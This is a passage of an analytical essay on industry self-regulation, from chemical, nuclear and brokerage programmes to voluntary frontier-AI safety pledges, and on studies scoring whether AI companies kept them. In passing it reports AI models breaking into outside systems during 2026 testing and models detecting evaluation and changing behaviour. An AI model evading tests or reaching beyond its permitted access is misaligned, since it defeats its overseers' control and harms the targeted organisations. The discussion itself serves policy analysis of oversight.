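Their own solution was to use instrumental variables, which here means factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. For example, suppose regulators make Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although that plant faced no such pressure. Any change in pollution there is then more plausibly due to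 the programme.

This reasoning fails if Dow also uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume such transfers are not important, and they test whether their instruments are consistent with one another. Any transfer of cleaner methods would make Responsible Care look better than it was. About a quarter of their sample were single-plant firms, which have no other plants to draw on. For these they used other instruments, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

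The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with statistically similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The early version covered fewer plants. Most of its tests found no average effect on pollution per employee, and a few found an increase of 7% to 9%. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found the reduction that the programme promised.

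Promising to pollute less may have led companies to pollute more because regulators and campaigners took membership as a sign of care and put less pressure on them. This is only one explanation, and the emissions data can't confirm it because they don't include managers' reasons for acting as they did.

Responsible Care did better on accidents than on emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and concluded that membership made accidents less likely. Perhaps companies already had more reason to prevent accidents, because an explosion stops production and gets into the news, while routine emissions do neither. If so, the programme was most useful where members already wanted the result and needed help achieving it.

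Responsible Care also changed how members treated other companies. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized chemical firms. Some said the program had only led them to write down what they already did, while others said it had changed how they thought. But all 16 had begun auditing the carriers that transported their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. Data on emissions from members' own factories would not show these changes.

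### What happened when outsiders had to check

From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from an outside auditor, which let researchers study the effect of auditing separately from the effect of membership. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same period. They too used instrumental variables to account for who chose to join.

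Vidovic and colleagues found that certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no statistically significant effect.

This suggests that adding external evaluators isn't always enough to fix a weak pledge, because an auditor can improve only what the audit covers. Nash describes the voluntary reviews that preceded the 2005 rule. A team interviewed staff, walked around the plant and checked that the company had, for example, a documented plan for chemical spills in transit, but didn't assess whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it.

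A study of what changed in 2005 may also miss part of the benefit of checking, if earlier voluntary reviews had already improved some plants. About half the members had been through one by July 2000. These reviews were weaker than independent certification, though, because chemical industry managers sat on the review teams.

### Expulsion and the quality of members

Adverse selection occurs when an arrangement attracts the participants its organisers least want, as when people who expect to fall ill are the keenest to buy health insurance. This appears to have happened with Responsible Care and with Sustainable Slopes, a programme for American ski resorts. High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action* reports on a study co-written by Jorge Rivera of George Washington University, which found that Sustainable Slopes had no outside oversight, specific standards or sanctions.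 Participating resorts were more likely than others to score poorly on conservation groups' environmental scorecard.

A credible threat of expulsion might deter such companies. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that heavier polluters were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

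Lenox and Nash only speculate that expulsion explains the difference. The four programmes are in different industries and differ in many other ways, and a trade association whose members are mostly clean may find it easier to expel the rest. Still, the result fits the signalling argument, since a careless company is more likely to be expelled.

The trade association for chemical distributors has expelled members that refused outside checks. It suspended several companies that missed its 1992 deadline for assessing themselves, and they rejoined once they had complied. In 1995 it expelled three that refused an outside review of their written policies. It later required auditors to visit members' sites and expelled nine more companies for refusing. The association wouldn't publish their names, which spared them some embarrassment.

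Nash explains that the distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Under Responsible Care, chemical manufacturers had to check their distributors, and their contracts let them do so at any time. A distributor with ten suppliers could face ten different audits. Many preferred one strict audit that all their suppliers would accept. Nobody had yet measured whether this made distribution safer.

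The manufacturers' own association was more lenient. Some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to improve, but the association said it had expelled none. Lenox suggests that its leading members put up with laggards because companies as large as Dow and DuPont benefit so much from a better industry reputation that they will pay for it even if others contribute little.

### ISO 14001, an audited standard that seemed to help

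The International Organization for Standardization publishes a standard for environmental management called ISO 14001. To be certified, a facility must adopt an environmental policy, set targets, train its staff and keep records. An outside auditor then checks that this system exists and is in use, and returns periodically. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on pollution. It also doesn't require a certified facility to publish its audit.

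Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash nevertheless found benefits in two studies published in 2005. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* covered more than 3,700 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with environmental law. *Covenants with Weak Swords* covered more than 3,000 facilities classed as major pollution sources under the Clean Air Act and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others. Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance record, and tried to correct for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to seek certification.

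If that correction worked, audited self-regulation can improve behaviour even when auditors look mainly at procedures. If it was incomplete, part of the apparent benefit comes from good managers who would have cut pollution anyway. The contrast with Responsible Care after 2005 may also reflect differences in who chose to be audited. The chemical association required its members to be certified, including reluctant ones. Facilities generally chose to seek ISO 14001 certification, though some did so because a customer insisted. In 1999, for example, Ford and General Motors announced that they would require it of their direct suppliers.

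### Did investors reward membership?

Michael Barnett and Andrew King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), studied how chemical companies' share prices moved when another company had an accident. They used an event study, which compares a share's return around the time of an event with the return expected from the rest of the market's movements. An accident at one company tended to lower the share prices of others in the industry. This spillover shrank after the industry began Responsible Care, its self-regulation program.

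The programme therefore seems to have benefited companies in years when the pollution studies found no improvement. If it prevented accidents, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran concluded, investors may have been right to see one company's accident as a weaker sign that others would have one too. But investors may also have thought that Congress was less likely to pass new laws against an industry that appeared to be policing itself, which would have protected share prices whether or not the plants were any safer. So a favourable reaction from investors is poor evidence that a coalition has changed what its members do.

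### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals, with a regulator behind it

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power everywhere.

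Roughly every two years, a team of the institute's staff and experienced people from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant. The team watches operators and maintenance crews work and compares what it sees with the institute's standards. It discusses problems with the plant's managers and reports to the company's chief executive. The institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

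The reports are confidential, but the industry's chief executives learn how one another's plants have done at a private annual meeting, which gives them a personal reason to care about a poor rating. The companies also jointly own an insurer that requires membership of the institute and considers the ratings when setting premiums. Since federal rules require plants to carry insurance, leaving the institute would be far more serious than leaving an ordinary trade association.

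The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that licenses nuclear plants, can also shut them down. King and Lenox note that the institute twice revealed its own assessment to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees described the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", meaning that a company that ignored its peers risked intervention by the regulator.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania illustrates how much the industry's self-regulation depended on the government regulator. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, had privately criticised the plant for years without getting enough improvement. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then strongly criticised the operating company's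 senior management, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure had more force once the company needed to satisfy the commission before it could reopen the plant.

Rees considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Its contribution is difficult to measure because every company with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no similar American plants for comparison. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe the lack of a comparison group as a general problem in concentrated industries, where nearly all firms tend to adopt a programme at the same time.

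### FINRA: when expulsion means leaving the business

Nearly all American brokerages must belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes its rules can't simply leave. FINRA can end a broker's career by barring them from working for any of its members, and it can close a firm by expelling it.

FINRA took its present form in 2007, but Congress provided for self-regulation of this kind in 1938. The organisation writes rules, most of which need the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. Its examiners visit firms and go through their records, and it uses computers to look for suspicious trades. When FINRA's enforcement staff think a firm has broken a rule, they can negotiate a settlement or bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal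 court.

In 2021 FINRA used these powers to order the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation over misleading information, system outages and other failures. But its examiners can miss misconduct. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a FINRA member while he ran one of the largest frauds in history through its investment-advice business, which was largely outside FINRA's authority. A review that FINRA commissioned concluded in 2009 that its examiners had nevertheless come across facts they should have pursued.

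FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms often hired them. So the records had some influence on employers, although many customers still dealt with repeat offenders. Because membership is compulsory, the study can't show how much worse misconduct would be without FINRA.

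### Which features went with real effects

| Programme | Who checks | What a member can lose | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mostly the member itself | Little in practice | No reduction in pollution, possibly an increase; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Membership | No detectable further effect on pollution or accidents |
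| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | The certificate, and perhaps customers | Lower emissions and better compliance with the law |
| INPO | Institute staff and people from other plants | Standing among peers, insurance and, through the regulator, permission to operate | Credited with fewer risks, but no outsiders for comparison |
| FINRA | Its own examiners | Money, or the right to do business | Real punishments, but almost no outsiders for comparison |

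The programmes with the strongest sanctions are the hardest to evaluate, because such sanctions leave few companies outside the programme to compare with members. Confidence in the nuclear institute and FINRA is therefore based more on how they work than on measured results. The best statistical evidence is about weaker programmes, and much of it is discouraging.

King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to rely on campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, have someone impartial assess compliance, and give members a forum to revise the rules. The results for Responsible Care after 2005 suggest that impartial assessment does little without the discipline. A company can pass an audit of its procedures every few years and pollute as much as before if nobody with power over it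 cares about the result.

### How far AI developers resemble these industries

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. King and Lenox think that having few members helped the nuclear institute, but they add that regulation had reduced competition between those members. In the 1980s most American electricity companies served their own territories at prices that state officials approved, so a company lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. AI developers sell to the same customers, and sharing a safety technique may also reveal how a company trains its models.

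Small numbers also make expulsion awkward. The chemical distributors' association could lose a dozen members and survive, but a coalition of five that expels one member no longer covers a fifth of the companies it was meant to restrain. The expelled company can also go on training models.

AI models also change faster than nuclear reactors. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspector who returns after two years finds much the same machine. An AI developer can replace its best model several times in that period. An AI inspectorate would need either to keep people inside the companies more or less continuously or to inspect how the companies make decisions, which changes more slowly. Responsible Care's auditors inspected procedures, with no detectable benefit.

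It is also unclear what an AI inspectorate would count. Chemical plants had to report their emissions in pounds, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, and researchers still argued for years about what the figures implied. King and Lenox say a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody has an equivalent unit for the danger of an AI model. Counting incidents wouldn't solve this, because a company that looks harder for problems will find and report more of them. There would also be few non-members to compare with members, since most frontier developers sign the same pledges.

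The largest difference is that no regulator like the nuclear commission or the SEC backs AI coalitions. The planned Standards Authority would copy FINRA's structure but reportedly start without government oversight. Unless the law required developers to join, as it requires brokerages to join FINRA, a developer that disliked a ruling could resign and keep selling its models.

Customers could supply some of the missing pressure. Nash thought that environmental codes might work best when large, well-known companies imposed them on their business partners, as the chemical manufacturers did with their distributors. Banks, hospitals and government departments could refuse to buy from AI developers that lack a certificate, and insurers could refuse to cover those developers. This would probably work better against failures that hurt the buyer, such as a leak of patients' records, than against a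 catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. It would also do little about models that developers use only internally, because those have no customers.

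## Seven tests of a joint pledge, applied to the wording of four of them

A joint pledge with no regulator behind it depends heavily on its wording. If the wording is vague, a company can do as it likes and still claim to have kept its promise, and critics will struggle to prove otherwise. Game theory and the record of other industries suggest seven tests for the wording. To take a simpler case first, suppose the restaurants in a small town draw up a joint pledge on hygiene.

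### The tests

The pledge should be deep, meaning it requires more than members would do anyway. A promise that cooks will wash their hands fails, because the law already requires it. A promise to close one day a month for a thorough cleaning passes if no restaurant does so now. Depth is the most important of the seven tests, because a pledge that requires nothing new can't change what members do, even if it passes the other six.

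A pledge should also be specific, which means naming an act and a date. If restaurants promise to replace every wooden chopping board by 1 March, then on 2 March they either have or haven't. If they promise only to give hygiene the highest priority, they can claim to be doing so even when their kitchens are dirty.

A pledge should burden careless firms more than careful ones. Spence made the same point about degrees. A restaurant that invites customers to look round its kitchen loses very little business if the kitchen is clean and a good deal if it is dirty, so customers can learn something from the invitation. They learn nothing from knowing which restaurants have paid a £200 membership fee, because it costs clean and dirty restaurants the same.

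One test is whether outsiders can check that members keep their word. For example, if restaurants pledge to put their latest inspection reports in their windows, anyone can see whether they have done so. A pledge to keep the fridge below five degrees is also specific, but outsiders can't check it if only staff may enter the kitchen.

A member may break the pledge visibly and still face no consequences, so the pledge needs a sanction. Each restaurant could leave a £2,000 deposit with a solicitor and lose it for breaking the rules. A clause under which members "will reflect on any shortcomings" imposes no penalty. Checking and punishing work best together, as the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability implies. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, summarises that account as three conditions: others can observe what an organisation does, a competent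 body can require it to justify its conduct, and that body can impose consequences. Rost finds all three in American regulation of AI medical devices, where the Food and Drug Administration can order recalls and withdraw a device's authorisation.

The pledge should be joint, meaning that members act together or on condition that others do too. Each restaurant could promise to train its own staff without a coalition. But if the restaurants agree to stop selling raw oysters in August provided that all of them stop, none loses diners to the place next door. Governments set a similar condition in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It could take effect only once at least 11 parties, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it.

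Lastly, a pledge is durable if members can't freely amend or leave it just when it becomes hard to keep. A restaurant that must give a year's notice can't drop the oyster ban on the first hot weekend, as it could if members were allowed to revise their policies on their websites at any time.

These tests apply only to the pledges' wording. Companies sometimes keep promises that nobody could enforce, and researchers have scored how often AI developers have done so.

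### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments. The companies promised to:

- have both their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
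- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by offering rewards;
- develop watermarks or other means for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for;
- give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
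- build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Much of this required little beyond what the companies were already doing. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had more than 50 outside experts look for dangers. Any developer has reason to guard its unreleased weights, because a rival that stole them would get an expensive model for nothing. Helping doctors detect cancer is also a business opportunity. The promise about watermarks probably required more change, since reliable markers were not yet in general use.

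The commitments also covered fewer models than they might seem to. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. These promises therefore applied to no language model then on sale. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the day of each release. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments gradually come to cover every leading model. If it refers to the day of release, they cover only models that beat everything already available, and a developer whose new model comes a close second to a rival's can skip the outside testing without breaking its commitment.

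Signing required almost nothing of some companies. Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*. The month before, Apple had published comparisons in which people preferred the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to those of Apple's best model. The promises about particular models therefore probably didn't apply to any model Apple had built, on either reading of "current".

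The text contained no deadlines. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but they specified no consequence for leaving earlier. The administration that had brokered the commitments left office in January 2025.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu as well as the largest American developers.

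Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions. It would also explain how it had chosen the thresholds, how it would keep risks below them, and what it would do if a model reached one.

A developer might decide, for instance, that a model crosses the risk threshold if it can guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. If tests showed that a new model could do this, the developer would have to add safeguards, such as filters that block the relevant requests, and judge whether they reduced the risk enough before going further. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, the developer promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

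That promise is the most demanding in any of the four texts. A company that kept it might have to abandon a model after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. But the company itself sets the thresholds and decides whether the model has reached them and whether the safeguards are good enough. It should set them with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", though nobody else has to approve them.

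A company can also move the threshold. The signatories said their approaches might evolve with the science, and that they would publish any changes and their reasons. Suppose a model reaches a threshold in March. In April the company decides the threshold was too cautious and publishes a revised framework with an explanation, and in May it releases the model. The company may be right, because early thresholds involved a lot of guesswork, but it could say it had kept its pledge even if it was wrong.

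The promise also does not depend on what rivals do. A company has to stop if its model crosses the threshold the company set, even if a competitor with a similar model and a laxer threshold continues.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out of a lunch on 29 September 2026. Nearly two dozen technology executives attended, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), but only six signed the accord alongside Trump. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. Both companies had signed in 2023 and at Seoul.

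The accord's terms fit on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of them, including four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer wants) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
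2. An internal team makes sure that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

News reports differ on how firmly the companies committed to the four layers. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the layers as a mandate, whereas Eastland reports that companies "should" adopt them. The accord's firmest wording comes near the end, where the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The accord therefore recommends the layers to every company that trains or deploys frontier models, but only six companies promise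 to adopt them. Many more companies deploy such models than train them, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it is not yet clear whether the deployers will adopt the accord.

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". This goes further than the early reviews under Responsible Care, which didn't assess whether a company's plans worked. However, each AI company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a company designs its monitoring to catch only a model's most flagrant attempts to break into other systems, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended.

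The signatories also did not choose a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could give specialists months of access to its staff and unreleased models, another could pay a consultancy to read its policy documents for a week, and both could say they had an independent auditor. Even the specialists might miss something, because some recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, a problem that Rost discusses.

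The accord contains no penalties and does not require either company to publish its audit results, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. PYMNTS also reports that when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing in the summer of 2026, some of the targeted organisations never noticed. Outsiders therefore can't rely on victims to reveal that a company's controls have failed.

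On 3 December the White House announced that officials and the companies had agreed on some dates. CNA (2026), which carried Reuters' report, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, both quote the announcement.

| Deadline | What should happen by then | How firmly the companies promised it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor | They agreed to do it |
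| 31 December 2026 | Each company announces a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | They agreed to do it |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company has minimum internal standards for its controls | They "committed" to it |
| 31 January 2027 | An independent board committee meets to review compliance with the accord | They "will aim to" do it |

The promise about the board committee has the softest wording. A company that only aims to hold a meeting in January hasn't broken its promise if it holds the meeting in March. The promise also covers only whether the committee meets to review compliance, so the company could satisfy it even if the committee met on time and learned that the company was behind on everything else.

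The dates for technical controls have a more serious weakness. In LaCasse's summary, companies are to establish internal controls by 31 January, but the White House's wording is "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which are rules that each company writes for itself. The part of the accord that bears most directly on the summer's break-ins is the technical controls that would keep a model from breaking into other systems. For these, the companies agreed only to announce a plan by 31 December, and the published milestones include no date for finishing the work.

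### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles are the loosest of the four texts. The launch statement carried by IT-Online describes them as a way to frame "human values and limits" against which people might judge their choices. The ten principles recognise AI as an engine of human progress, and they call for:

- AI that serves people and the environment;
- prudence at the frontier;
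- human accountability;
- new opportunities in work and education;
- a fair sharing of benefits and burdens.

LaCasse adds that developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep them under human control.

It would be hard to prove that a company had broken most of these. Suppose a developer tests a new model for two weeks and releases it. A critic may think six weeks would have been prudent, but a call for prudence doesn't settle who is right. Human control is a clearer standard, because a model that breaks into another company's systems against its developer's wishes is plainly out of control at that moment. The developer could still reply that it regained control within hours, and the launch statement names nobody to judge whether that is good enough.

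Some who welcomed the principles described more concrete duties. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now had to put them into practice, for example by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by continuing to test the system as it changes. George Osborne of OpenAI said that AI developers had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". If this were a rule, it would be very deep, since OpenAI would have to hold back a model whenever its safety work had fallen behind. But it was a remark at a launch, and it doesn't commit the company to delaying anything.

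Microsoft reportedly signed the looser text, but Nadella did not sign the firmer White House accord. This is weak evidence that Microsoft found the accord's terms too burdensome, because the White House may not have asked the company to sign.

### How the four texts compare

| Test | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, with its December milestones | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
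| Deep | A little | Yes for many signatories | Probably for some signatories | No |
| Specific | Some acts, no dates | Yes on publishing a framework | Yes on the team and auditor, no on finishing technical controls | No |
| Dearer for careless firms | Hardly | Only if thresholds are strict | Partly | No |
| Checkable | Public reports, but not security | Publication, but mostly not how companies apply thresholds | Hiring, if companies disclose it, but not findings | Hardly |
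| Sanction | None | None | None | None announced |
| Joint | Slightly | No | Slightly | No |
| Durable | Meant to last until regulation, but free to leave | Companies can amend their approach if they publish reasons | No cost to leaving | No cost announced |

Seoul is a close call on depth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published the kind of framework that signatories promised, so the duty to publish added little for them. However, Google DeepMind published its framework only four days before the summit, which may have prompted it. Many of the other signatories had no such framework. The promise to stop could be much deeper, but a company that sets its threshold high enough will never have to act on the promise.

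How much the accord adds to existing commitments and practices also varies by company. According to Eastland, several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators. OpenAI's board had also set up a safety committee in 2024. Crowell & Moring say many developers already have internal safety teams. The accord may have required more of the other signatories, depending on what each already had in place in September.

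Whether the accord would burden a careless firm more than a careful one depends mostly on the auditor. In the earlier example, a careless developer stayed out because it would lose 8 by admitting an evaluator and gain only 5 in reputation. If it can choose a lenient auditor that finds only half the problems, its loss might fall to 4, and it would gain by signing. The board committee must see that the company fixes problems, which makes it harder to benefit from a lenient auditor, but only for problems that somebody reports to the committee.

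A company that breaks one of these pledges may suffer even though none of them is known to contain a penalty. Newspapers may report the breach, and customers or staff may leave. The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that mislead consumers, which might include falsely claiming to have hired an independent auditor. Specific wording helps because it is much easier to show that a company lied about an auditor than that it was imprudent. The table still lists no sanction for any of the pledges, because these losses depend on outsiders noticing the breach and choosing to respond.

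Two of the pledges have a small joint element. In 2023 the companies promised to share information and to set up or join a forum for developing common standards, and four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise concerns under competition law. They also have common deadlines, so no company has to hire an auditor before its rivals do, though doing so would put it only slightly behind them. A common deadline would help more with a step that could put a company further behind, such as delaying a release, but none of the four texts sets a deadline for such a step.

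### Whether vague texts become firmer

Defenders of these pledges can reply that a vague text is only a start. Companies that don't yet trust one another, or don't know which safety tests are useful, may be able to agree only on general aims, which they can make more exact later. Governments did this to protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, they agreed to cooperate on research but promised no particular cuts in the chemicals that deplete it. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their consumption of the most important ones, and later to phase them out.

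Responsible Care is a less encouraging precedent. The chemical industry waited 16 years after launching it before requiring certification by outside auditors, and researchers then found no detectable effect on emissions.

The accord's milestones support the reply on one point. In September the companies promised to work with an external auditor but set no date. Nine weeks later they agreed to hire one by the end of the year. From 1 January anyone can ask a signatory for its auditor's name, and a company without an auditor will have missed the deadline.

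The December announcement changed little on the other tests. It mentioned no duty to publish findings, no promise that depends on what rivals do, and no penalty, even for missing the deadlines that LaCasse, citing the news site Semafor, calls binding. The deadlines also came out of a meeting with government officials, so they are better evidence of what companies will accept when an administration follows up than of what they would do on their own.

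The administration may follow up again. Crowell & Moring report that the task force Trump announced on 4 October includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is therefore due around 1 February 2027, the day after the last milestones. If companies have missed them, officials could say so or recommend turning the four layers into law. The accord's signatories said only that turning them into law "may make sense" over time.

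The texts haven't become steadily firmer. The Seoul commitments were tighter than those of 2023 because they added a deadline, risk thresholds and a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below those thresholds. The 2026 accord added an outside check on each company's controls and a role for its board, but it has no equivalent of that promise, the only one that could oblige the companies to stop. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed both texts, the second in a month when several of their leaders were calling for slower development. They may still consider the Seoul promise to be in force.

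## Studies that score whether signatories kept their pledges

Several groups have compared companies' joint pledges with what those companies later made public. The resulting scores can mislead, because a company can score well for keeping a promise that required nothing new of it, or badly because it kept a promise without telling anyone.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. It scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on what they had published by the end of 2024.

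### Turning a promise into a score

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each in the commitments' own words, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. One indicator comes from a promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of a company's products. The commitments don't explain what empowering a team involves, so the researchers required a company to identify such a team publicly and to have documents showing that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, and the other 14 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, got a 0.

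A 0 means the researchers found insufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. They used only what companies had published about themselves and excluded leaks and news reports. They considered this fairer because each company could then control its own score.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. That is a modest result, because two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the remaining cases by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, so a company accused of breaking its word would have plenty of room to argue.

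### Who scored well, and on what

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, while Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The average is 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on the version of the study. In the published conference proceedings, it is 53.3% in the results but 54% in the abstract.

Each indicator counts equally. OpenAI lost one point for not showing that it had a programme to detect insider threats and another for not supporting initiatives to help citizens understand AI, although the first failure could matter far more.

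Some points were easy to get. All 16 companies got a point for reporting what their models can do, which a company with a model to sell wants to do anyway. They also each got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Watermarking had the highest average score of the eight commitments, at 92%, partly because the eight companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for it. Watermarking accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so this rule could raise each of those companies' overall scores by as much as 13 percentage points.

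Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies to show that they had tested for every kind of danger the commitments list.

The average score for rewarding outsiders who find flaws was only 34%, though much depends on how strictly one reads the promise. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty, which pays people who report security problems, but Wang and colleagues gave it none because Salesforce hadn't specified that the bounty covered its AI systems. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, was more lenient and thought the wording was so vague that even a bounty excluding many problems with models arguably complied. Google,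 Microsoft and Meta all had bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman concluded that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

The same article cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." Wang and colleagues still gave OpenAI the point for internal testing, as their method required, because the company had published evidence that it tested its models. Their yes-or-no indicator is based on disclosure, so it doesn't measure whether the testing was thorough.

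### Model weights, and what companies can safely reveal

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple, and the average was 17%. (The results section of the proceedings gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the company scores.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Some of the zeros mean little, because the White House asked every signatory to make the same commitments, including companies that mostly don't develop models.

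A company can reasonably object that a detailed account of its defences would help a thief, and Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could undermine it. They also acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they had done.

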